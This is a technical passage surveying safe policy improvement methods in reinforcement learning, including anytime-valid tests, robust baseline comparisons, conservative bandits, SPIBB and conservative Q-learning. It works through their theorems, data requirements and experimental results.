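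All these figures hold only if the testers fix the number of problems in advance. If they check after every batch and stop as soon as the candidate is far enough ahead, each check gives a candidate that is no better than the baseline another chance to pass by luck, and the error rate exceeds $\delta$. Wu and colleagues also describe a test that allows checking at any time. It tracks the total held by an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets a fixed fraction of the current total on the candidate at each problem. If the candidate is no better than the baseline, the gambler's expected total never grows, and the chance that the total ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.05$, the candidate passes once the gambler has 20 units. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds a gate from tests of this kind for agents that modify themselves.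 The gate keeps the baseline whenever the evidence is inconclusive, so it may never replace the baseline.

A new policy can raise the average score and still fail on items the baseline solved. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, studied language-model agents that edit their own written instructions and keep any edit that raises the average score on a validation set. On the OfficeQA benchmark, accepted edits broke 42.8% of the items that an agent based on DeepSeek-V4 had already solved. Wang and colleagues instead propose accepting an edit only if it passes a paired test and breaks no more than a set share of solved items. An edit with eight wins and no losses would pass the test at the 5% level, but one with five wins and three losses would not. Under this rule, the share of broken items fell to zero and the final score rose from 32.9 to 45.1. However, the guarantee holds for one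 comparison at a time, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their agents reuse the same validation items from edit to edit.

A developer can also test some abilities separately. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires a candidate to show a clear gain on at least one main measure, and on every protected measure the lower bound must rule out more than a small loss. A developer could protect the drug-dose questions in the earlier example this way, but each protected measure needs its own data. By Hoeffding's inequality, if the score hasn't changed, it takes 3,700 dose questions to rule out a loss of more than two points.

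### Comparing both policies in the same environment

Pairing works because a hard problem is usually hard for both models, so much of its difficulty cancels out of the difference. Petrik and colleagues use the same idea for uncertainty about the environment. They start from an environment estimated from logged data, and a set $\Xi$ of environments close enough to it to be plausible. Write $R_\xi(\pi)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ in environment $\xi$. The standard test adopts a new policy if its worst case is at least as good as the baseline's best case:

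$$\min_{\xi\in\Xi} R_\xi(\pi) \ \ge\ \max_{\xi\in\Xi} R_\xi(\pi_b).$$

The baseline can fail this test against itself. If its return is 0.55 in one plausible environment and 0.65 in another, its worst case doesn't match its best. The two sides of the inequality assume different environments, but only one environment is real. Petrik and colleagues therefore compare both policies in the same environment and look for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain:

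$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ \bigl[R_\xi(\pi) - R_\xi(\pi_b)\bigr].$$

Choosing the baseline gives a gain of zero, so the maximum can't be negative. If the true environment is in $\Xi$, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline.

One example shows that the standard test can reject a policy that is better than the baseline. The new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in a state that the data describe precisely. Both policies then make the same choice in an uncertain state, where the outcome is either +10 or −10. The new policy earns 1 more in total whichever outcome is true, but the standard test rejects it because the test compares the new policy's worst case (−9) with the baseline's best case (+10).

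The policy with the largest guaranteed gain may have to choose at random. In another example with two plausible environments, the new policy can either keep the baseline's first action and correct a later mistake, which helps only in the first environment, or take a different first action, which helps only in the second.

| Policy | Return in environment 1 | Return in environment 2 | Guaranteed gain |
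|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Same first action, later mistake corrected | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Different first action | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Half of each | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each deterministic policy gains nothing in one of the environments. Choosing between the two policies by coin toss gains 0.5 on average in both environments. So a method that considers only deterministic policies can miss all of the available gain.

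Petrik and colleagues also bound how far their solution $\pi$ can fall short of the best possible policy $\pi^*$:

$$R(\pi^*) - R(\pi) \ \le\ \min\left\{\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\bigl(\bar e_{\pi^*} + \bar e_{\pi_b}\bigr),\ \ R(\pi^*) - R(\pi_b)\right\}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, and $\bar e_{\pi^*}$ and $\bar e_{\pi_b}$ are the limits on the model's error, averaged over the states that the best policy and the baseline visit. For a policy that only maximises return in the estimated environment, the corresponding bound uses the largest error anywhere, including in states that no sensible policy visits. The first term is rarely small, though. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, returns lie between −100 and 100, and the fraction in front of the bracket is 19,800. The two average errors would have to total less than about 0.01 for this term to be informative.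 Otherwise only the second term is useful, and it guarantees only that the new policy does no worse than the baseline.

Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the largest guaranteed gain is NP-hard, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Even finding the worst environment for one given policy is NP-hard, because the same environment has to be bad for the new policy and good for the baseline.

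The problem is tractable when the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly, because the baseline's return is then the same in every plausible environment. It is then enough to maximise the new policy's worst-case return, which takes polynomial time. The practical algorithm assumes these effects are known even when they aren't, because the baseline usually produced the data and its actions are the best documented. If the assumption fails, the true environment may lie outside the set of plausible environments, and the proof no longer applies. In a simulated website and a battery-trading task, the algorithm improved on the baseline by more than the standard test did when data were scarce. It did so by keeping the baseline's actions in poorly documented states. The baseline bootstrapping method of Laroche and colleagues makes this fallback an explicit rule.

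### Staying near the baseline while learning

Sometimes a learner has no separate test phase, because it can only find out what works by trying it on real users. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. In each round the learner chooses one of $K+1$ options, one of which is the current default. If option $i$ has expected reward $\mu_i$, the default has expected reward $\mu_0$ and the learner chooses option $I_s$ in round $s$, the requirement is

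$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t \qquad \text{for every round } t.$$

The difference between the two sides acts as a budget. Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and $\alpha = 0.1$. Each round on the default adds 0.05 to the budget, while a round on an option that earns nothing subtracts 0.45. Since an untried option might earn nothing, the learner has to play the default nine times before trying one.

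In each round, the Conservative UCB algorithm first considers the option with the highest plausible reward. It tries that option if a low estimate of the resulting budget is not negative; otherwise it plays the default. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the requirement holds in every round. Compared with unrestricted learning, the algorithm has an extra loss of order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$, up to a logarithmic factor. A simpler plan, which builds up the whole budget before experimenting, multiplies the usual loss by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, or 20 in this example. *Conservative Bandits* also proves that no algorithm can avoid the extra loss entirely, and that not knowing $\mu_0$ in advance makes little difference.

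This guarantee is weaker than "no worse than the baseline". It always allows a loss of $\alpha$, and with $\alpha = 0$ playing the default would never build up any budget. It also covers only the running total, so after 9,000 rounds on the default, the learner in the example could play a worthless option for 1,000 rounds in a row. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) is stricter and requires the expected reward in every round to be at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's.

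The budget is harder to manage when actions affect later states. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out that an action can be harmless now but lead to a state where even the baseline does badly, so returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget. They also show that no learner can guarantee that the rewards it actually receives will meet the condition, since even the best policy can get low rewards by chance. They therefore apply the condition to expected rewards. If the task consists of separate episodes that all begin from the same state, their condition becomes the bandit condition, with whole policies in place of single options.

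### Certified advice from a language model

A learner can also test a teacher's suggestions one at a time, before acting on them. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, built a controller that makes two decisions. It first decides whether asking a language model for advice is worth the price, and then whether to follow the answer. For the second decision, the learner keeps a lower bound $L(s,a)$ and an upper bound $U(s,a)$ on the value of each action, assuming optimal play afterwards. The advised action $a$ gets a certificate only if

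$$L(s,a) \ \ge\ \max_{a'} U(s,a') - \epsilon.$$

If the bounds are valid, the advised action is within $\epsilon$ of the best one. For example, if the advised action has a lower bound of 0.62 and no action has an upper bound above 0.70, the advised action is at most 0.08 worse than the best one.

The certificate assumes optimal play after the advised action and does not compare the advice with what the learner would have done. In the two-route task, if the best possible policy succeeds 90% of the time on either route, the difficult route can get a certificate even though the student succeeds on it only 10% of the time. The controller also requires the advised action to have a higher estimated value than the learner's own choice, but that estimate comes with no guarantee. To bound the total loss, Shihab and colleagues have to assume separately that the learner still performs well in the states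 the advice leads to.

They tested the controller on two tasks from BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds with written instructions, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters as advisors. For the first decision, the controller subtracts a margin of error from the estimated value of asking. The margin their theorem requires was so large that the controller never asked, so its results were identical to those of a learner without advice. With a much smaller margin, fitted to data, it did ask. These results are for the smaller advisor, and those for the larger one were similar.

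| Method | Return, first task | Calls | Return, second task | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always ask | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| Ask with the fitted margin | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

Following advice all the time made the learner much worse on both tasks. The controller improved results on the first task and made no significant difference on the second. The gain seems to come from asking rarely rather than from choosing when to ask, because a fixed schedule that made the same number of calls early in training did about as well. The fitted margin was meant to cover the error 90% of the time, but in the cases where advice looked worthwhile it did so only 47% of the time, or 85% after Shihab and colleagues fitted those cases separately.

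The certificate itself filtered advice poorly. When Shihab and colleagues replaced half of the advice with wrong actions, the certificate let through about 47% of the wrong actions and blocked about a third of the correct ones. Switching it off slightly raised the return. The proof requires valid bounds on the value of every action, but this learner had only approximate bounds.

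## Keeping the baseline's choices where data are scarce

Logged data usually cover some decisions well and others barely. A cautious learner can depart from the baseline where it has many records and copy it everywhere else. Laroche and colleagues built this rule into an algorithm called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), where "bootstrapping" means falling back on the baseline.

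There was good reason not to use the practical algorithm of Petrik and colleagues, which treats the effects of the baseline's own actions as known. Many baselines occasionally take every action in every state. With such a baseline, the algorithm treats the whole estimated environment as correct, so it gives no protection.

### The copying rule

SPIBB needs a dataset, the baseline's action probabilities and a threshold $N_\wedge$ that the user chooses. It has four steps:

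1. Count how often each state–action pair occurs in the data.
2. Estimate the environment. The estimated chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ is the share of recorded cases in which it did, and the estimated reward is the recorded average.
3. Mark every pair that occurs fewer than $N_\wedge$ times as rare.
4. Among all policies that give each rare action exactly the baseline's probability, find the one with the highest return in the estimated environment.

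Each round of the last step computes the current policy's action values in the estimated environment and then updates the policy in every state. The update copies the baseline's probabilities for the rare actions and gives all the remaining probability to the frequent action with the highest estimated value. Laroche and colleagues illustrate this with a four-action state. The last column shows a variant that comes up again below.

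| Action | Estimated value | Data | Baseline | SPIBB | One-sided variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | rare | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | frequent | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | frequent | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | rare | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Average estimated value** | | | **2.6** | **3.0** | **3.2** |

An unrestricted learner would always choose action 4, which has the highest estimated value. But that estimate comes from very few cases and may be luck, so SPIBB keeps the action's probability at 0.2. Action 1 looks worst, but its estimate is just as unreliable, so SPIBB keeps its probability unchanged too. SPIBB can reallocate only the 0.7 that the baseline gives to actions 2 and 3, and it gives all of it to action 3.

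With a threshold of zero, SPIBB is ordinary optimisation in the estimated environment. With a high enough threshold, it returns the baseline unchanged.

### The theorem and its proof

Write $\hat R(\pi)$ for the return of a policy in the estimated environment, $V_{\max}$ for the largest possible absolute return, and $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ for the numbers of states and actions. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SPIBB's policy $\pi$ has a return of at least $R(\pi_b)-\zeta$, where

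$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|2^{|\mathcal S|}}{\delta}}\ -\ \bigl[\hat R(\pi)-\hat R(\pi_b)\bigr].$$

The first term allows for estimation error and shrinks as the threshold rises. The bracket is the improvement that the estimated environment predicts. It is never negative, because the baseline is one of the policies SPIBB can choose. If the predicted improvement is larger than the first term, $\zeta$ is negative and the theorem guarantees a gain.

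Let $\varepsilon$ be the square root in the formula. The proof first shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every frequent pair has estimated next-state probabilities that differ from the true ones by at most $\varepsilon$, summed over next states. The factor $2^{|\mathcal S|}$ comes from having to cover every possible set of next states.

Rare pairs have no such bound, so the proof removes them as separate choices. It combines each frequent action with the copied rare actions that follow, until SPIBB can choose freely again, and treats the sequence as one longer action. All the policies SPIBB can choose treat rare actions identically, so they differ only in how they use these longer actions. The data contain enough examples of each longer action because the baseline collected the data and followed every frequent action with its usual behaviour.

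If two environments differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in this way, the return of any one policy differs between them by at most $2\varepsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Hence

$$R(\pi)\ \ge\ \hat R(\pi)-\frac{2\varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad R(\pi_b)\ \le\ \hat R(\pi_b)+\frac{2\varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

and subtracting the second inequality from the first gives the theorem.

An earlier guarantee by Petrik and colleagues has a similar formula but requires enough visits to every state-action pair, so it is useless if even one pair never occurs in the data. Laroche and colleagues note that this would have been the case in all their experiments. In SPIBB, a pair with few visits reduces the possible improvement but leaves the guarantee intact. For a fixed $\zeta$ and $V_{\max}$, SPIBB's data requirement also grows only with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, whereas the requirement for importance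 weighting grows exponentially with the length of the task.

### How many visits the theorem requires

The numbers are still enormous. Take 25 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.95$ and returns of at most 1, and require $\zeta=0.1$ with $\delta=0.05$. The earlier formula, for the case where every pair reaches the threshold, gives

$$N_\wedge=\frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|2^{|\mathcal S|}}{\delta}\approx 320{,}000\times 25.6\approx 8.2\text{ million}$$

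visits to each of the 100 pairs. With that much data, the learned policy is within 0.1 of the best possible one. SPIBB's own formula, with no credit for predicted improvement, has a 32 in place of the 8 and gives 33 million. Some of this may be slack in the proof. Laroche and colleagues suspect that the 2 in $2\varepsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is unnecessary, and without it the figure would return to 8.2 million.

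The experiments used thresholds of roughly 5 to 100. At $N_\wedge=20$, the first term of $\zeta$ is 128 for an environment of this size. The baseline had a return of 0.4 and could lose no more than that, so the theorem gave the tested policies no protection, and the threshold is in practice a tuning parameter.

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, lowered the requirement by removing the factor $2^{|\mathcal S|}$. They rewrite an action with many possible next states as a chain of yes-or-no steps that check whether it leads to state 1, then, if not, whether it leads to state 2, and so on. The policy's return stays the same. The logarithm becomes $\ln(8|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|^2/\delta)$, which grows much more slowly with the number of states. Because each step has only two outcomes, they can also replace the general error bound with a tighter one from the beta distribution.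 The user runs SPIBB as before, because the rewriting happens only in the proof.

| Formula | Visits per pair, 25 states | Visits per pair, 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair reaches the threshold | 8.2 million | 25 million |
| SPIBB | 33 million | 101 million |
| SPIBB, two outcomes per step | 18 million | 22 million |
| SPIBB, two outcomes and beta distribution | 13 million | 17 million |

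Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that these counts are still infeasible. For their experiments, they took a workable threshold, calculated the $\zeta$ it implied and used their formulas to find the lower threshold allowed for the same $\zeta$. The two-outcome formula, for example, lowers a threshold of 20 to about 11. In a grid world, the tightest version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data. But at such thresholds $\zeta$ is far larger than any possible loss, so the benefit comes simply from running SPIBB with a lower threshold.

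Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, did the same calculation for Wet Chicken, a standard test in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall without going over. To rule out a loss of more than 8 from a baseline return of about 30, SPIBB needs 1,832,114 visits per state-action pair, but the threshold that worked best was 7. Later work also uses low thresholds. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) combine SPIBB with a filter against dangerous actions and use a threshold of 3 in a maze game with 118,000 states.

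### Dropping rare actions

Laroche and colleagues also tried a one-sided variant, which may lower the baseline's probability on a rare action but never raise it. In the four-action example, it drops action 1, which looks worst, and gives the freed probability of 0.1 to action 3, but it still doesn't raise the probability of action 4.

This variant has no safety proof, because the decision to drop a rare action depends on an unreliable estimate. The best available action may, for example, fail in both of its recorded trials. The harm should usually be small, though, because the baseline rarely takes these actions. If it took an action 5 times in 1,000 visits to a state, its probability of taking that action there is about 0.5%. A competent baseline also tends to choose better-than-average actions, so the ones it seldom takes are mostly poor, and dropping them helps more often than it hurts.

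The main test was a 5-by-5 grid, where the learner starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite one. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, backwards 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. The baseline's return is 0.4 and the best policy's is 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets of each size, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories. They trained a policy on each dataset with every algorithm and measured its true return. They then compared the algorithms by their average return over all runs and over the worst 1%.

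Ordinary optimisation beat the baseline on average, but its worst runs were catastrophic, sometimes even with very large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so seldom that a large dataset may contain them only once or twice, and one lucky outcome makes such an action look excellent. The other methods had different weaknesses:

- The high-confidence test of Thomas and colleagues was nearly safe, but its average stayed well below the best policy.
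- A method that maximises the worst-case return kept to the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, and ignored the goal.
- A method that subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions had an excellent average, but only with the penalty set to 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like ordinary optimisation, and at 0.004 it avoided the goal. Even at the best setting, it had some disastrous runs on small datasets.

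The one-sided variant stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs, and its average matched the penalty method's. SPIBB did slightly worse on both measures, but fell a little below the baseline only with a low threshold and 10 trajectories.

A second experiment used randomly generated environments with 50 states and varied the quality of the baseline. When the baseline was only slightly better than random, ordinary optimisation and the penalty method did best on both measures, and the SPIBB algorithms were too cautious on small datasets. When the baseline's performance was 90% of the way from random to optimal, the one-sided variant had the best average. Laroche and colleagues judge only the two SPIBB algorithms safe in the worst 1% of those runs.

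"Safe" is a little generous here, because they accept a loss of half the distance between the baseline and the best policy. For such a strong baseline, that is about 5% of the distance between random and optimal play. They add that their theorem predicts a loss of this kind, but with a threshold of 10 it would permit a loss more than a hundred times larger than the whole scale from random to optimal play, so it hardly explains why the actual loss was small.

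For larger tasks, SPIBB can also learn action values directly, without first estimating the environment. After a recorded step with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the target for the action value is

$$r+\gamma\Bigl[\sum_{a'\,\text{rare}}\pi_b(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')+\Bigl(\sum_{a'\,\text{frequent}}\pi_b(a'\mid s')\Bigr)\max_{a'\,\text{frequent}}Q(s',a')\Bigr].$$

In the four-action state, the outer bracket is $0.1\times1+0.2\times4+0.7\times3=3.0$, as in the table.

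Laroche and colleagues used this version to train a neural network on a simulated helicopter task. Positions and speeds are continuous, so no state occurs twice, and the team instead counted recorded cases of the same action in nearby states, giving closer ones more weight. With 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps, the same network without the SPIBB rule did worse than the baseline on average. With the rule, it beat the baseline on average at every threshold from 1 upwards, and in the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more. The theorem doesn't apply to these approximate counts.

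### An error budget instead of a threshold

With a threshold of 20, SPIBB treats a pair with 19 visits as unknown and one with 20 as fully known. Nadjahi and colleagues proposed a gentler rule called soft bootstrapping. Each state has an error budget $b$, and the new policy must satisfy

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\bigl|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\bigr|\ \le\ b,$$

where the error $e(s,a)$ is proportional to one over the square root of the number of visits. An action with four times as many visits can therefore change by twice as much at the same cost. The faster of their two algorithms takes probability from the action with the lowest estimated value and gives it to the one that offers the largest gain per unit of error, until it has spent the budget.

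Nadjahi and colleagues give two safety theorems. One limits the loss to $bV_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ if the new policy's average advantage over the baseline is non-negative in every state of the estimated environment. Their algorithms satisfy this condition only if they stop after one round of improvement. The guarantee for the full algorithms comes from the other theorem, which makes the extra assumption that the average error at the next state–action pair is at most $\kappa$ times the error at the current one, for some $\kappa<1/\gamma$.

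Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption fails in very simple environments. Suppose one state has a single action, which leads to one of $n$ end states with equal probability. If the data contain $N$ visits to the first state, those visits are split among the end states, so the average error grows by a factor of at least $\sqrt n$. With two end states, the assumption fails for any $\gamma$ above 0.71. Scholl and colleagues also tested the random environments that Nadjahi and colleagues had used. For $\gamma$ above 0.6, they found no baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption everywhere. It fails because branching spreads the data more thinly at each step, and nearly every realistic environment branches.

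They then repaired the method by adding the missing advantage condition to the algorithm and changing how it estimates the baseline's action values. Nadjahi and colleagues had applied Hoeffding's inequality to values computed from the estimated environment, but the inequality covers averages of independent observations. The repaired version uses the average return that followed each state-action pair in the data, and its proof assumes that those returns are independent.

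In 10,000 runs on each of two benchmarks, the best member of the SPIBB family was another one-sided method without a proof. It counts only increases in probability against the budget. The original soft algorithm came second, the repaired one was close behind, and the two hard-threshold algorithms came last. Methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions generally had higher averages than every member of the family, but they did worse in the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce.

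Scholl and colleagues chose the settings for those runs purely for performance. They also ran the repaired algorithm on Wet Chicken with settings that make its guarantee meaningful. The baseline's return was 29.5, the best possible was 43.1, and the guaranteed minimum was 21.5.

| Recorded steps | Worst 1%, Hoeffding bound | Worst 1%, bound that also uses the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
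| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 |

No run fell below the guaranteed minimum. But it took a million steps in a 25-state environment to gain a few points over the baseline, and the guarantee still allowed a loss of 8.

### Shared data in multi-agent training

SPIBB has also been used in training several agents against each other. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) starts from a method in which each player keeps a growing collection of strategies and plays a mixture of them. In each round, every player trains a new strategy to do as well as possible against the others' current mixtures. This normally takes a separate set of games for each player, but Bighashdel and colleagues record one set of games between the current mixtures and train all the players on it.

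One version applies the SPIBB rule, with each player's own mixture as the baseline. This fits the theorem's assumption that the baseline collects the data. On Leduc poker, a small two-player card game, the rule gave better results than reusing the data without protection. It still fell well short of separate training, even though Bighashdel and colleagues used hindsight to pick the best threshold between 0 and 50 in every round, which a real user couldn't do.

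The rule was too cautious because a good reply to an opponent often requires moves that the current mixture seldom makes, and SPIBB can't make those moves more likely. Bighashdel and colleagues had more success changing the data, by having players follow the strategy in training half the time while recording games. The results came close to those of separate training with half as many games. A learner that can collect new data may therefore do better by trying uncertain actions than by copying the baseline.

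### When a teacher collected the data

When a student learns from a teacher's logs, the student is the baseline but the teacher chose the recorded actions, so an action can be rare in the data even if the student takes it often. SPIBB still copies the student's probability for that action, but the proof no longer works, because the data don't show what usually happens when the student follows its own policy.

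SPIBB can make the student worse in the two-route task. Suppose the student always uses method X on the difficult route and succeeds 10% of the time, while the teacher almost always uses method Y there. The teacher's log contains only one use of X on that route, which happened to succeed. Because X is rare in the log, SPIBB copies the student and keeps using X on that route. But X never fails in the estimated environment, so the difficult route looks worth 1.0 and the safe one 0.9. The log has plenty of data on the choice of route, so SPIBB is free to change that choice and always takes the difficult route, which lowers the true return from 0.82 to 0.10.

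This is much less likely with data from the student, because every recorded trip along the difficult route would have used X. By the time SPIBB could change the choice of route, it would also have plenty of evidence about X.

Copying the student also prevents it from learning much from the teacher. SPIBB can only redistribute the probability that the student already gives to frequent actions. In this example the student never uses Y, so it can't start to, no matter how often Y succeeds in the log. The one-sided variant can move probability from X to Y, but only if X looks worse than Y, and here X's single lucky success makes it look better.

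Laroche and colleagues tested one case of mismatched data, keeping the same grid and baseline but collecting the data with a policy that moved at random. Both SPIBB algorithms still clearly outperformed the other methods, though they were not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and at most 20 trajectories. The one-sided variant was now slightly worse than SPIBB, because an action's rarity in random data is not evidence that the action is bad. Random data are a fairly easy case because they include every action about equally often in each state, whereas a skilled teacher's data are narrow and may leave out the actions the student usually takes.

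Another option is to make the teacher the baseline. The theorem then applies unchanged if the teacher's action probabilities are known, but it compares the new policy with the teacher's. The student is guaranteed not to get worse only if the teacher outperforms the student's original policy by at least $\zeta$. In the two-route task, the teacher outperforms it by 0.08.

Counting has a more basic problem with language models, because the state includes all the text so far. After the first few tokens, almost no state in a dataset of long responses occurs twice. Nearly every pair is therefore rare at any threshold above 1, and SPIBB returns the baseline almost unchanged. To learn more, it would have to treat similar texts as the same state, as the helicopter experiment did with nearby positions, and the theorem would then no longer apply.

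## Pessimistic value estimates in offline reinforcement learning

SPIBB depends on counting state–action pairs, which fails when states rarely repeat. In large tasks, offline reinforcement learning (learning from a fixed dataset) usually trains a neural network to estimate action values instead. The network estimates a value for every action, and its estimates tend to be too high for actions that nobody has tried. Pessimistic methods counter this by using a low estimate of a policy's value wherever the data leave that value uncertain.

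### Why untried actions look good

The usual training target for an action value is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The learner estimates the next state's value using the actions its new policy would take, which may not occur in the data. The new policy also favours the action with the highest estimated value, and that estimate often has a large positive error.

Suppose ten untried actions are all truly worth 0.5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates averages 0.65. This excess of 0.15 enters the target for the previous state, where taking the highest estimate adds a further excess. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the total can build up to about 15. A learner with access to the environment would try the overrated action, get a poor result and lower its estimate, but with a fixed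 dataset the error stays.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compares predicted values with actual returns on a simulated hopping robot. A standard precaution against overestimation is to train several networks and use the lowest of their estimates. With two networks, the predicted value of the learned policy was still 3.7 million above its actual return, and with twenty it was 24,000 above. The paper's own method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), predicted a value 43 below the actual return.

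### The penalty in conservative Q-learning

CQL adds a penalty to the ordinary squared error. Let $\hat\pi_b$ be the policy that takes each action as often as it occurs in the data. In every recorded state, CQL minimises

$$\alpha\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_b}[Q(s,a)]\Bigr)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_b}\bigl[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\bigr].$$

The first expectation pushes down the values of actions that the new policy $\pi$ takes, and the second pushes up the values of actions in the data. The weight $\alpha$ sets how strong the effect is. If the learner stores its values in a table, the minimum is

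$$Q(s,a)=\text{target}-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

An action therefore loses value if the new policy takes it more often than the baseline did, and gains value if the new policy takes it less often. Averaged over the new policy's own choices, the loss is $\alpha D(s)$, where

$$D(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

This divergence is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise. With two actions and a baseline of (0.9, 0.1), it grows quickly as the new policy moves away:

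| New policy | Change in first action's value | Change in second action's value | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | $+0.11\alpha$ | $-1.0\alpha$ | 0.11 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | $+0.89\alpha$ | $-8.0\alpha$ | 7.1 |

Kumar and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate of the new policy's state value is no higher than the true value in any recorded state. With perfect estimates of rewards and transitions, any positive $\alpha$ is enough. With limited data, $\alpha$ must be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the sampling error, and the $\alpha$ their formula requires is inversely proportional to the divergence. In a single state, for example, the policy (0.8, 0.2) needs an $\alpha$ 64 times as large as the policy (0.1, 0.9) does. The bound covers only the average over the policy's actions, so CQL can still overrate single actions, especially those that the baseline takes often.

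The second expectation has to use the action frequencies in the data, which matters when a teacher collected the data. Suppose the teacher took two actions with frequencies (0.9, 0.1), and a developer uses the student's probabilities, (0.1, 0.9), in the second expectation because the student is the baseline. A new policy with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) then gets a bonus of $1.78\alpha$ instead of a penalty. Kumar and colleagues prove that every substitute distribution gives some policy a bonus like this, so the lower bound no longer holds.

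### Both parts of the safety guarantee

Choosing the policy with the highest CQL value is equivalent to maximising a penalised return in the estimated environment:

$$\hat R(\pi)-\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[D(s)\bigr],$$

where the average is over the states that $\pi$ visits there. CQL thus has no hard threshold like SPIBB's, but it charges for every departure from the baseline. The charge can be prohibitive. If the student gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.1% and the teacher gives it 50%, copying the teacher has a divergence of 249.

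From this objective Kumar and colleagues derive a safe policy improvement theorem. The baseline is $\hat\pi_b$, and the tolerance is

$$\zeta=2\left(\frac{C_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}C_T}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal A|\,(D(s)+1)}{n(s)}}\right]-\bigl[\hat R(\pi)-\hat R(\hat\pi_b)\bigr].$$

Here $n(s)$ is the number of records from state $s$, and $C_r$ and $C_T$ are constants that depend on $\delta$ and describe how large the errors in the estimated rewards and transitions can be. The part before the minus sign is the possible loss from sampling error. It shrinks with more data and grows with the divergence. The part in square brackets is the predicted improvement, as in SPIBB's theorem. It is at least $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ times the average divergence, because the baseline's penalty is zero and the new policy's penalised return must be at least as high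 as the baseline's return.

Keeping the sampling error small takes about as much data as it does for SPIBB. In the earlier example with 25 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.95$ and returns of at most 1, limiting the first part of $\zeta$ to 0.1 takes about 30 million records per state even with a divergence of zero, and about 240 million with a divergence of 7.1. These figures use the transition error bound from the SPIBB proof and ignore errors in the rewards.

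Oddly, the guarantee requires data even when the divergence between the two policies is zero, though a policy can't be worse than itself. The proof bounds the estimation errors of the two policies separately. Petrik and colleagues avoided this by comparing both policies in the same environment.

The theorem also covers only values stored in a table. Kumar and colleagues extend the lower bound to linear models and, under simplifying assumptions, to some neural networks, but they leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. Their experiments used deep networks on D4RL, a benchmark of simulated control tasks with fixed datasets, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Plain imitation of the data is the closest match to the theorem's baseline.

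| Dataset | Imitation | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-expert | 107.0 | 104.8 |
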